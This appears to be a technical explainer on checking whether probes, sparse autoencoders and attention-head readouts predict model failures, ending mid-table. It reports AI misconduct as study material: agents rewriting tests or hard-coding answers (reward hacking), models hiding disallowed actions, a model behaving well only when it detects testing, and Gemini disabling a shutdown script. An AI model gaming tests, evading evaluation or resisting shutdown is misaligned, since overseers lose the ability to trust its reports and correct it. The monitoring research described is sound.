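# Testing interpretability methods against model behaviour: how well probes and sparse autoencoders predict system-level failures

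## What probes and sparse autoencoders measure, and what a system-level failure is

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that studies what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. Researchers with access to a large language model, the kind of system behind assistants such as Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, can read every number it computes while processing a text. They hope to learn things from those numbers that the text alone would not show, such as whether a programming assistant is about to fake its results. Two widely used tools are the probe, a small classifier that looks for one chosen property, and the sparse autoencoder, which breaks the numbers down into a long list of candidate properties. Each tool has standard quality scores, which measure how well it does its own narrow job but not whether its output predicts what the model will do. To test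 that, researchers have to compare the output with a separate record of the model's behaviour.

### Activations and layers

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector (an ordered list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, describe the computation as a running sum. Each layer reads the current vectors, computes two updates and adds them on:

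$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

The attention step (Attn) mostly moves information between token positions, while the multi-layer perceptron (MLP) step transforms the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into probabilities for the next token.

An activation is the vector that a model computes at a given layer and token. Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, has 26 layers, and each activation contains 2,304 numbers. A text of a thousand tokens therefore produces 26,000 activations, or about sixty million numbers. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) notes that such lists are opaque to human readers. Inspecting the numbers one at a time helps little, because a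 single unit of the network often responds to several unrelated concepts. Most methods therefore look for directions, which are weighted combinations of all the numbers in an activation. A method's readout is whatever it reports about the model on a given input, such as a score or a list of active concepts.

### Probes

A probe predicts a label from an activation. The usual kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number in the activation $h$ by a learned weight, adds up the products and a constant $b$, and uses the logistic function to map the total to a value between 0 and 1.

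$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-u}}$$

The result $p$ estimates the probability that the label applies. A total of 0 gives 0.5, a total of 3 gives about 0.95, and a total of −3 gives about 0.05.

To train a probe, researchers collect texts whose labels they know ($y = 1$ where the property is present, $y = 0$ where it is absent), run the model on them and store the activations from one layer. They then adjust $w$ and $b$ to minimise the average cross-entropy:

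$$-\left[\,y \log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)\,\right]$$

This penalty is close to zero when the probe gives the correct label a high probability, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. Training the probe does not change the language model. A simpler method skips the optimisation and sets $w$ to the average activation of the positive examples minus that of the negative examples.

Since a text yields one activation per token, the designer must also choose how to combine the token scores, for instance by taking their mean or maximum. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes how a probe can serve as a safeguard. The probe reads a layer from the middle of the model, and when its score passes a threshold, the system can run a misuse mitigation instead of continuing to generate text. Low cost is a large part of the appeal, since the model has already computed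 the activations. The Gemini probes did better than language models at the same classification task and cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run.

Barez and colleagues take high probe accuracy to mean that the activations contain the information, but this does not establish that the model's later layers use it. The probe may also rely on something correlated with the label, as word frequency is with part of speech. Barez and colleagues consider probes appropriate for early detection and for triage before further analysis, but not for evaluating a model's alignment or safety.

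### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can find only what its designer thought to label. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, needs no labels, and *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), an early application of the method to language models, presented this as one of its main advantages. An SAE is a small separate network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Its first half, the encoder, computes how strongly each dictionary entry is present:

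$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\, h + b_{\mathrm{enc}})$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so an entry is either absent or present to some positive degree. The decoder then rebuilds the activation from these strengths:

$$\hat{h} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\, z + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

Each column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is one direction in the dictionary. An SAE feature is one of these directions together with its strength on a given input. The dictionary has many more features than the activation has numbers. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) includes an SAE with about 65,000 features for the 2,304 numbers of a Gemma 2 2B activation. Only a few features should be active at once. Chanin's own SAEs for the same layer allow 50 or 100 active features.

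Training pulls in two directions, and the loss function has a term for each:

$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one. The second is the sum of the feature strengths multiplied by a constant $\lambda$; a larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer features active but makes the reconstruction worse. Penalizing the number of active features would be more direct, but that number does not change when a strength changes slightly, so it provides no gradient for training. Designers also usually fix the length of every dictionary direction at one. Otherwise the SAE could lower the penalty by shrinking all its strengths and lengthening its directions to match, without reducing the number of active features. Some newer variants drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ largest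 strengths.

Training an SAE produces numbered features without names. Researchers label a feature by collecting the passages on which it is strongest and identifying what they have in common, now usually with a language model. To grade the label, a second model uses it to predict which unseen passages will activate the feature. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) mentions another method, intervening on the model along the feature's decoder direction and observing the effect. *Position* (2025), which recommends SAEs for discovering unknown concepts, defines a feature as interpretable if its values correspond to the presence or absence of a single concept. A label based only on the strongest passages is a guess about the feature's weaker activations. It also describes only the texts that activate the feature and omits what the model then does with them.

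Early hopes for SAEs went well beyond labelling. The 2023 paper cites the ambition of "enumerative safety", in which a complete list of a model's features would guarantee against dangerous behaviour such as deception. Chanin notes that more recent comparisons with supervised methods have cast doubt on the quality of SAEs.

### A coding agent that cheats on its tests

An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a file editor or a command line. Suppose a company gives a coding agent a faulty program and a set of automatic tests, and tells it to repair the program until the tests pass. Instead of repairing the program, the agent can cheat by rewriting the tests or by making the program return the exact answers the tests expect. Researchers call this reward hacking. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company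 Goodfire, reports it in 50 to 96 per cent of runs across three open models and three benchmarks.

Suppose a researcher builds a probe for cheating. She writes 1,000 sentences, half about people who cheat and half about people who do honest work. She trains the probe on 800 of them and tests it on the other 200, where it labels 95 per cent correctly. That figure is a local score, which measures how well a readout does its own narrow task. Local scores for a sparse autoencoder include its reconstruction error, the accuracy of its feature labels, and how well a simple classifier can recognise a known concept, such as a text's language, from a handful of features.

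The company, however, wants to know in which runs the agent will cheat. To find out, the researcher needs behavioural ground truth, which is a record of what the model did, obtained without using the method under test. She could let the agent attempt five hundred tasks, compare the test files before and after each run, run the finished program on tests the agent never saw, and have programmers read the doubtful cases. If she read only the runs with high probe scores to save effort, she would record every cheating run the probe missed as honest, and the probe would appear to miss nothing.

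A system-level failure is a bad outcome of a whole run, agent or trained model, such as a run in which the agent cheats. The 95 per cent is weak evidence of how well the probe will predict such failures. The sentences describe cheating by other people, so a direction that separates them may track the topic of a text. Such a probe would respond when the agent opens a file with a comment that warns against hard-coded answers, but might not respond when the agent writes hard-coded answers itself. An agent may also consider a shortcut and then reject it, so a probe could correctly detect the concept in a run without cheating.

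The probe also scores only single tokens or short passages, whereas the failure belongs to a run that may contain thousands of them. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) handles this by scoring at both levels. Its main test set has 6,282 agent traces (complete records of a run), cut into 25,004 harmful and 91,585 benign chunks, an average of between 18 and 19 per trace. A trace counts as positive if any chunk in it is harmful. Under this rule, an error rate that looks negligible for a chunk can be unworkable for a whole trace. If a probe raised a false alarm on only 1 per cent of benign chunks and its errors were independent, it would flag about 17 per cent of harmless traces of average length.

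### Accuracy, base rate, AUROC and distribution shift

Accuracy is the share of cases that a predictor classifies correctly. It depends on the threshold that separates "yes" from "no", and it is misleading when one of the two answers is rare. If 20 runs in 1,000 involve cheating, a predictor that labels every run "honest" is 98 per cent accurate but detects none of the cheating.

The base rate is the share of positive cases in the population, here 2 per cent, and it affects how likely an alarm is to be correct. A probe that flags 90 per cent of cheating runs and 5 per cent of honest ones would raise 18 correct alarms and 49 false ones among those 1,000 runs, so roughly one alarm in four would be correct. If half the runs were cheating, the same probe would raise 450 correct alarms and 25 false ones. Many probing datasets contain equal numbers of positive and negative examples, so results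 on them overstate how reliable alarms will be when the failure is rare.

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Chance gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. With 20 cheating and 980 honest runs there are 19,600 pairs, and an AUROC of 0.9 means that the cheating run has the higher score in 17,640 of them. AUROC needs no threshold and does not depend on the base rate, so it is convenient for comparing methods across datasets. But because it ignores the base rate, it cannot show how many alarms will be false in use. It also gives weight to thresholds that no operator would choose, such as one that flags half of all honest runs. The cyber-misuse study therefore reports a partial AUROC, which covers only false-positive rates up to 10 per cent and is rescaled so that chance is again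 0.5.

Distribution shift is a difference between the data researchers fit a method on and the data they use it on. The probe in the example was trained on short English sentences but is applied to source code, error messages and the agent's notes to itself. Goodfire's researchers faced a version of this problem when they derived an internal direction for cheating from simple synthetic code examples and needed a signal that would remain reliable in long agent runs. A score on held-out sentences from the original collection cannot reveal the resulting loss of accuracy, because those sentences share the training set's peculiarities.

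### Readouts in production monitors

Most monitoring of agents today does not use activations. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes the typical arrangement, in which one advanced AI agent reviews another agent's actions and the reasoning text that the other agent writes as it plans. The institute's pre-release tests of models indicate that several properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening. Its *Technical primer* (2026) adds that many monitoring techniques are new and that their effectiveness and limits are poorly understood.

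The same worry has changed the plans of one of the largest interpretability groups, the team at Anthropic, which develops Claude. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains why the team has moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks and towards work that could help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers had announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). One of Lindsey's reasons is that models now do more of their problem-solving without showing it in their written reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning text of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Another reason is that models have already misbehaved outside the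 laboratory, using cyber exploits against real people and systems and trying to cover up disallowed actions.

According to Lindsey, tools that translate a model's internal activity into text are forming the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs in production, although the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Local scores are not enough to decide how far to rely on such a monitor, because that depends on how well it predicts the model's behaviour.

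Some failures, such as rewriting a test file or breaking into someone else's server, leave a trace whatever the model writes about them, and researchers can compare a readout with that trace. Unspoken assumptions are harder to check. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used text translations of activations to find cases in which the model assumed it was being evaluated but did not mention it. They supported the finding with other interpretability techniques and with variations of the prompt. Agreement between two internal methods is weaker evidence than a record of behaviour, since both may respond to the same misleading pattern in the activations, but it may be the only evidence available for an unspoken assumption.

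## Stating the prediction and choosing the outcome that will test it

A researcher who has built a probe for cheating could make four different claims: that the activations contain information about cheating, that the agent uses this information when it chooses what to do, that changing the activations would change whether it cheats, and that the probe's score on a new task predicts whether the agent will cheat there. A company that wants to catch cheating runs needs the fourth claim to be true, but the probe's accuracy on held-out sentences is evidence only for the first.

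### Four claims about a readout

In *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use causal inference to work out which evidence supports which claim. Even showing that information is present in a model's activations takes more than an accurate probe, because a probe can sometimes reach high accuracy on random labels by memorising them. A probe of the same kind trained on random labels should therefore do much worse than the one trained on the real labels.

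To show that the model uses the information, researchers have to remove it and check whether the model performs worse. Joshi and colleagues give the example of BERT, an older language model from Google. Linear probes read parts of speech from its activations with more than 97 per cent accuracy, but when researchers removed the information that such probes use, BERT predicted words almost as well as before.

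An intervention tests whether changing an activation changes behaviour. For example, researchers might add a direction associated with refusal to the activations and find that the model refuses more requests. This shows that they can control refusal on the prompts they tried, but not that the model normally refuses by way of that direction. A large addition can produce activations that never occur in ordinary use, and other pathways may also lead to refusal. An effect on some prompts also does not establish that the direction plays a role on all of them. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an SAE feature for refusal that researchers identified on chat-formatted text, but that failed to carry over when the same model read ordinary web text.

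A researcher can test a forecast without intervening on the model. She records the readout, writes down her prediction, and runs the model on inputs unlike those she used to build the readout. Joshi and colleagues rank evidence on three rungs, from observation at the bottom through intervention to counterfactuals (what would have happened in one particular past run), and hold that evidence from one rung cannot support a claim on a higher one. A forecast is a claim about association, so it belongs on the bottom rung, but it can still be hard to get right because the association has to hold under distribution shift. Someone investigating a single incident may ask a counterfactual question, such as whether the run would have been honest had one activation been different. Answering it requires a model of everything else that would have stayed the same, which interventions alone do not supply.

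In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers with the evidence behind them. Roughly half the claims could be read as stronger than the evidence supported. The count depends on how readers interpret verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates". Joshi and colleagues attribute the gap to unsettled vocabulary rather than to unreliable findings.

### Writing a prediction that can fail

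Lee and colleagues propose three standards for interpretability claims and connect each to a use. A claim is falsifiable if a test could prove it wrong, and engineers need falsifiable claims to repair a known fault. A claim is reproducible if repeated analyses find the same mechanism, even when the input changes slightly. Researchers need reproducible claims to detect bad reasoning behind an answer that looks correct. A claim is predictive if it states in advance what will happen under given conditions, and researchers need predictive claims to anticipate failures that nobody has yet seen.

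In their assessment, none of four common families of method meets all three standards. They rate probing "yes" for reproducibility and "maybe" for the other two. SAEs fail on reproducibility, because the concepts they recover depend on the data used to train them, and are rated "maybe" on the other two. Attention patterns fail on all three. These grades are judgements rather than measurements, and an experiment described below gives some reason to doubt the grades for attention patterns.

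An example from Lee and colleagues shows how to choose test inputs. A model that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish has to give the doctor a gender. Suppose one neuron (a single unit of the network) causes the model to choose the masculine form, and suppose that in the training data every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. The neuron might respond to doctors, in which case the model infers gender from profession, or to men, in which case the model shows no such bias. Both explanations fit the training data, so telling them apart requires a different kind of input, such as a sentence about a man who is not a doctor.

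Similarly, the cheating probe may be responding to the topic of a text rather than to cheating. The researcher should therefore include honest runs in projects whose files are full of warnings about cheating, and cheating runs in projects that never mention it. She could predict that in 500 repair tasks from new projects, the highest probe score before the agent's first edit will rank cheating runs above honest ones with an AUROC of at least 0.80. A result of 0.65 would refute this prediction. She should use only scores from before the first edit because a probe that responds only after the agent has rewritten the tests detects cheating but does not forecast it. She also has to choose the layer in advance so that she can't try them all and report the best.

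Barez and colleagues recommend an evaluation protocol that follows the same order. Users name the model, the layers and the behaviour, and define behavioural tests with clear success criteria. They choose baselines, such as random directions, individual neurons and supervised probes, before applying the method. Finally, they repeat the analysis with different random seeds and settings, and report failures as well as successes.

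### Forecasting a model's rule from its attention patterns

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, carried out a test of this kind on models small enough to train by the hundred. They trained 270 transformers (the network design behind current language models) to label strings of parentheses as true or false. Write $o(j)$ and $c(j)$ for the numbers of opening and closing parentheses among the first $j$ symbols of a string of length $n$. A model could learn a counting rule, under which a string is true if

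$$o(n) = c(n),$$

or a nesting rule, which also requires that no parenthesis closes before it opens:

$$o(j) \geq c(j) \quad \text{for every } j.$$

Every training string satisfied both the counting rule and the nesting rule, or neither, so a model could score perfectly by using either one. The string "())(" satisfies the counting rule because it has two parentheses of each kind, but it breaks the nesting rule because its third symbol closes a parenthesis that was never opened. Li and colleagues kept 1,000 strings of this type out of training and used them to find out which rule each model had learned.

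The models had one, two or three layers and also differed in width, weight decay (a training penalty that keeps a network's weights small), random starting weights and the order of the data. All reached at least 99 per cent accuracy on familiar strings. On unfamiliar strings, 66 models always followed the counting rule, while 28 matched the nesting rule at least 90 per cent of the time. Another 18, all with a single layer, classified unfamiliar strings by their first symbol, a shortcut they did not use on familiar ones.

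Li and colleagues based their prediction on the models' attention heads. Each head divides a fixed total of weight among the tokens it can read, and the weights show where it takes information from. They looked for heads whose weights, at the end of a string, separated the positions that break the nesting rule from those that don't. A head qualified if it did this on at least 80 per cent of the familiar strings that contained both kinds of position. They predicted that a model with at least one such head would apply the nesting rule to unfamiliar strings.

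Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96 per cent of those with a qualifying head favoured the nesting rule. Only 68 per cent of the models that favoured the rule had such a head, so the method missed the rest. A second experiment used 79 larger models that turn English statements into questions. Given "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", a model can front the first auxiliary verb, "doesn't", or the main one, "does". A head that attended to the main auxiliary in familiar sentences predicted that the model would front the main auxiliary, with 76 per cent precision and 85 per cent recall.

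Li and colleagues fitted predictors on 150 of the parenthesis models and tested them on the other 120, over 50 random splits. The attention-head rule, which relies on the models' internals, reached an AUROC of 0.85, but a simple predictor that used only each model's depth, width and weight decay reached 0.95. When they instead held out every model that shared one combination of depth and weight decay, the simple predictor fell to 0.54, close to chance, while the attention-head rule still reached 0.73. The internal readout was therefore useful mainly for models trained with a new combination of settings, and its accuracy on them was only moderate.

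The natural explanation is that these heads carry out the nesting rule. Li and colleagues tested this by ablation (disabling a component and observing the effect). They made every head spread its attention evenly over the earlier tokens. If the heads carried out the rule, the models should have followed it less often afterwards.

The result depended on the type of head. Some heads always attended more to positions that broke the nesting rule, and models with these heads followed the rule less after ablation. Other heads switched their attention depending on whether the last symbol itself broke the rule. Models with these heads followed the rule more after ablation, so the heads had been reducing use of the rule that their attention pattern predicted. Li and colleagues classified heads for this comparison by their attention on unfamiliar strings. When they used familiar strings instead, ablation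 tended to weaken the rule for both types, partly because a quarter of the switching heads behaved differently on unfamiliar input. In the question-forming models, ablation changed the use of the main-auxiliary rule by less than one percentage point on average.

A pattern can predict a rule without producing it if the same training conditions lead to both. Li and colleagues suggest that the switching heads may be a side effect of learning the nesting rule, or may malfunction on unfamiliar strings. They also suspect that the models contain backup mechanisms. Ablation lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6 per cent on average, and its effects on familiar and unfamiliar strings were weakly correlated (0.24). If ablating a component changes nothing on familiar data, that is therefore weak evidence that the component is unimportant elsewhere. The successful forecast also did not show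 how to change the models' behaviour, since disabling the switching heads to suppress the nesting rule would have strengthened it.

Causal tests can still help researchers find readouts that stay accurate on new data. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, predicted whether a language model's answers would be correct on five tasks. In one task, the model judges whether an item's price lies between two bounds, and the unfamiliar version replaces the dollar sign with a lira sign. For each task, they used a part of the activations already known to carry an intermediate result, such as whether the price exceeds the lower bound. They copied that part from the run on the new input into runs on other inputs that the model had answered correctly. If these runs produced the model's answer to the new input, that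 answer had probably come through the usual mechanism and was likely to be right.

On familiar data, this method did about as well as the model's own confidence, or slightly better. Under distribution shift, it improved the average AUROC by 13.84 per cent over earlier methods. Huang and colleagues judged single answers from a model whose mechanism they partly knew, while Li and colleagues compared many models. Together, the two studies suggest that a causal role is a good reason to expect a readout to generalise, but that a readout may also generalise without one.

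### Proxy tasks and kinds of outcome

Small transformers that judge parentheses are very different from an agent that cheats. Researchers usually cannot observe the failure they care about most, because it is rare or because it concerns models that do not exist yet. Google DeepMind's interpretability team argues in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that researchers should work on a proxy task, an objective task on today's models that measures progress towards the real goal. Success on a good proxy would make a researcher believe that she had come closer to that goal.

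The argument draws on the team's own work with SAEs. The team spent much of 2024 on them and measured progress mainly by how well they reconstructed activations for a given number of active features. The scores improved, but nobody could tell how a somewhat lower error affected an SAE's usefulness. The team learned more from testing a prediction that could fail, which was that a classifier built on a few SAE features would hold up better under distribution shift than an ordinary probe. It mostly did not, and the team cut back its SAE research, though it still values SAEs for discovering things that nobody thought to look for.

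Joshi and colleagues object that several internal explanations may all fit the proxy while only some of them fit the real target, so success on the proxy is weak evidence about the target unless the test rules out the explanations that fit only the proxy. The DeepMind team accepts a version of this risk and gives the example of a lie detector that responds only to explicit admissions such as "I should lie now". This detector would do very well on a benchmark full of such admissions but miss strategic deception. The team's remedy is to keep asking how the proxy could diverge from the goal and to test on different data. Researchers also disagree about when objective tasks are useful. According to the DeepMind post, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic finds them useful for validating a result at the end but not particularly helpful while the research is under way.

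Choosing an outcome largely means trading certainty about the right answer against closeness to the failure of interest. *Pando* (2026) gets high certainty about the right answer by fine-tuning language models (training them further on a small dataset) to follow a known decision rule about inputs with ten named fields. Other researchers plant a whole behaviour, such as a hidden objective, in a model organism, which is a model trained to serve as a test case. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, instead find unplanted odd behaviour in ordinary conversations, edit the prompt and measure whether the behaviour changes. The outcome in *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) is the misbehaviour a model shows after fine-tuning on a given dataset.

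| Outcome | What it gives | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Planted rule | An exact right answer for every input | Artificial tasks and a training run for each rule |
| Planted behaviour | Knowledge of which models have the behaviour, in more realistic tasks | Results vary with the training method and may not carry over to behaviour that arose naturally |
| Measured effect of a prompt edit | A tested cause of behaviour that nobody planted | Thirty responses per prompt and about $1–2 per investigation; effects of middling size drop out |
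| Task success or failure | Cheap, objective labels wherever a right answer exists | No distinction between ignorance, confusion and misconduct |
| Behaviour after further training | A true forecast, since the outcome does not yet exist | A training run for each case, and often a judge to score the behaviour |

Karvonen and colleagues count a prompt edit as having an effect if it changes the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as having no effect if it changes the rate by 15 points or less. The gap between the cut-offs makes the labels more reliable, because with 30 responses per prompt, few edits will cross from one group to the other by chance. A readout that does well on these edits may do worse on edits with effects between the two cut-offs.

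Planted rules give exact labels, but a tool's score may still depend on how researchers planted them. *How to train your model organism* (2026) tests this by retraining Pando's models for 80 decision rules and running each interpretability tool on both the original and retrained models.

Forecasts about further training need particularly careful baselines. *Alignment Forecasting* uses several kinds of information that require no access to activations, including how often the model misbehaved before fine-tuning and how weaker models turned out after training on the same data. A readout is worth using only if it improves on these. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) shows that a forecast can correlate strongly with the outcome without being specific to the training task. An internal reading taken before training on insecure code predicted how far that training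 would move the score on each prompt, with a correlation of about 0.79. But a reading for one training task predicted the effect of another nearly as well, so most of the forecast reflected how easily each prompt's score moves under either task, and little of it reflected the particular intent behind the data.

### Errors in the outcome measure

Fine-tuning a model on insecure code is the standard example of emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly on unrelated prompts. Researchers usually measure it by asking the model a few open-ended questions and having another language model score each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. A coherent answer with an alignment score below 30 counts as misaligned.

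The misalignment rate depends heavily on the scoring. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues scored the same answers with different judges and different rules for scores exactly on the threshold, and the rate ranged from 3.7 to 12.9 per cent (*Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, 2026). They also fine-tuned a model on harmless but unusual data, such as unpopular aesthetic preferences, and 5.9 per cent of its coherent answers counted as misaligned. A rate of 5 per cent after some other training could therefore arise simply because the training data differed from ordinary text.

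Errors of this size can make a good readout look poor. Suppose that 40 of 1,000 answers are misaligned, and that the judge flags all 40 along with 30 harmless ones. A perfect readout, which flags only the 40 misaligned answers, would flag just 57 per cent of the answers the judge flagged. Its AUROC against the judge's labels would be 0.79, counting ties as half. A bad readout can also look better than it is if it makes the same mistakes as the judge. Gupta and colleagues warn that probes for deception may respond to villainous personas or high-stakes vocabulary in honest text, and a judge that reacts to the same cues would count those false alarms as correct.

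The choice of prompts matters as well. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, present a benchmark called EMERGE, which replaces the single rate with separate measures of eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They fine-tuned eight open models on thirteen datasets and tested them on 3,202 items. For each behaviour they report the change as a share of the room left for it to get worse:

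$$\Delta = \frac{r_{\text{after}} - r_{\text{before}}}{1 - r_{\text{before}}}$$

where $r$ is the rate of the behaviour. If a model deceives in 60 per cent of cases before fine-tuning and 80 per cent after, $\Delta$ is 0.5.

Models fine-tuned on insecure code had an average misalignment rate of 0.00 on the eight questions that most studies use, yet discrimination had risen by 0.18 on this scale. Models trained on one set of flawed mathematics also scored 0.00, while deception had risen by 0.31. Across the 104 combinations of model and dataset, the usual rate correlates with the overall size of the change (rank correlation 0.84), but it does not reliably show which behaviour changed. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates, the largest difference on any one behaviour was typically 0.28, four times what sampling noise would produce. A researcher who tests a deception probe against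 the usual rate could therefore reject a probe that works, because the eight questions did not detect the deception.

A model can look less honest because it has become less capable. If fine-tuning damages its knowledge, it will give more false answers, and a judge that compares them with a reference will record more hallucination or deception. Domingues and colleagues run separate tests of knowledge, arithmetic and instruction following, and flag any model whose average falls by more than five percentage points while misalignment rises. Ministral-3-14B, the model with the largest behavioural change, lost 6.7 points, so part of its apparent misalignment may be lost ability. Gemma-3-4B lost nearly as much but its behaviour changed far less, which suggests that lost ability does not explain the whole pattern. The benchmark also excludes incoherent answers. The coherent share of Qwen3-8B's answers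 fell by 26.5 points, so the set left to score is smaller and possibly unrepresentative.

EMERGE averages the results of two judges from different model families, checks whether its ranking of models holds at other thresholds, and compares each fine-tuned model with a control trained on the same prompts with good answers. The controls showed almost no misalignment, so the test prompts alone did not cause the misalignment in the other models. Domingues and colleagues still do not regard the judges as ground truth. Only one person checked the judges' scores, and each combination of model and dataset had a single training run. A study of a readout can take a similar precaution by scoring the same outputs with more than one judge and at several thresholds, then checking whether the readout still outperforms its baselines.

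Better judges cannot help when the model behaves differently because it recognises a test. The DeepMind post reports that Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found a misalignment rate of 0 per cent. The model had become much better at noticing that it was being tested. When Lindsey's team subtracted a direction associated with this awareness from the activations, the rate rose to roughly 8 per cent. A probe for misconduct would have had no positive cases to detect in the original test results.

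Researchers can also record correctly what a model did but misjudge why. The DeepMind team studied Gemini 2.5 Pro in a setting where it sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of mathematics problems. In its written reasoning, the model seemed confused about whether to finish the problems or allow the shutdown. Once the prompt made clear that the shutdown took priority, the model always complied. If a probe for self-preservation had scored low on the runs where the model disabled the script, those scores would have been correct, but a researcher who used disabling the script as the outcome would have counted each of those runs as a miss.

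## Checking what the standard quality scores measure

A researcher who wants to predict cheating from SAE features must first choose an SAE, and she will usually pick one with good local scores. If her forecast fails, SAE features may not help predict cheating, or she may have picked a poor SAE because its scores were good. To tell which, she needs to know what the scores measure and how much they vary by chance.

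Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so researchers have to judge an SAE's dictionary by indirect measures. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) collected eight such measures and applied them to more than 200 SAEs of seven designs. It has since become the standard test suite.

### The SAEBench measures

Papers on new SAE designs usually lead with reconstruction. One way to express it is the loss recovered, which compares how well the model predicts the next token under three conditions:

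$$\frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}$$

Here $H_{\text{orig}}$ is the model's ordinary prediction loss, $H^*$ is the loss when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activation, and $H_0$ is the loss when zeros replace it. If the three losses are 2.0, 2.2 and 12.0, the SAE recovers 98 per cent. Karvonen and colleagues consider good reconstruction with few active features "necessary but not sufficient". An SAE with an unlimited dictionary could reconstruct every activation perfectly by storing a separate direction for each and switching on one at a time, but its features would explain nothing.

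Sparse probing tests whether a few features are enough to recognise a concept. SAEBench uses 35 yes-or-no tasks from five datasets, such as identifying the profession in a short biography, the language of a document or the topic of a news article. For each task, it averages every feature's strength over each text's tokens and picks the $k$ features whose averages differ most between positive and negative examples. It then trains a linear probe on those $k$ features alone and reports its accuracy on held-out texts. High accuracy with $k = 1$ means a single feature tracks the concept.

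Spurious correlation removal (SCR) tests whether an SAE keeps two concepts apart. Suppose a classifier has to distinguish professors from nurses, but every professor in its training data is a man and every nurse is a woman. The classifier will pick up gender along with profession and make mistakes on female professors and male nurses. SAEBench sets the $N$ features most closely associated with gender to zero and measures how far this repairs the classifier on a balanced set of people:

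$$S_{\text{SCR}} = \frac{A_{\text{abl}} - A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{base}}}$$

$A_{\text{base}}$ is the classifier's accuracy before the change, $A_{\text{abl}}$ its accuracy afterwards, and $A_{\text{oracle}}$ the accuracy of a classifier trained on unbiased data. If these are 0.60, 0.74 and 0.95, the score is 0.4.

Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) extends the idea to several classes. SAEBench trains one probe for each of several professions, sets the $N$ features most important for one profession to zero, and compares how much accuracy each probe loses. If the dentist probe loses 20 percentage points of accuracy while the other probes lose 2 on average, the score is 0.18.

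The automated labelling score measures how well a language model's labels describe an SAE's features. SAEBench tests each label on 14 passages, four that activate the feature and ten chosen at random. A judge uses the label to predict which passages activate the feature, and the score is the share of correct predictions, averaged over 1,000 features. A judge that always answered "no" would be right about ten times in 14, so the effective baseline is about 0.71 rather than 0.5.

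RAVEL tests whether changing some features can change one fact without changing related ones. A model that completes "Paris is in the country of" with "France" also gives French as the language of Paris. SAEBench encodes the tokens "Paris" and "Tokyo" with the SAE, copies selected feature strengths from Tokyo to Paris, and lets the model continue from the altered activation. Ideally, the model then places Paris in Japan but still gives French as its language. The cause score measures how often the intended fact changes, the isolation score measures how often the other facts stay the same, and the overall score is their average. A supervised method reached 0.87.

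Of the last two measures, one tests for absorption, a fault explained below, and the other tests whether an SAE can help remove dangerous biological knowledge from a model.

Researchers can compute sparse probing, SCR and TPP from stored activations without running the model again, so these scores cannot depend on how the model uses its activations. Different measures can also favour different SAEs. Matryoshka SAEs, whose nested dictionaries force the first features to reconstruct activations on their own, did best on five of the eight measures, although some other SAEs reconstructed activations better.

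### Running the same test on the same SAE

Chanin audited five of these measures, plus sae-probes, a later version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets and comes from Kantamneni and colleagues' comparison of SAEs with ordinary probes. Chanin ran each test five times on one published SAE for Gemma 2 2B, changing only the random seed, which affects, for example, which features the labelling test samples. Since the SAE stayed the same, any variation in a score was noise.

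| Score | Mean of five runs | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, $k = 5$ | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
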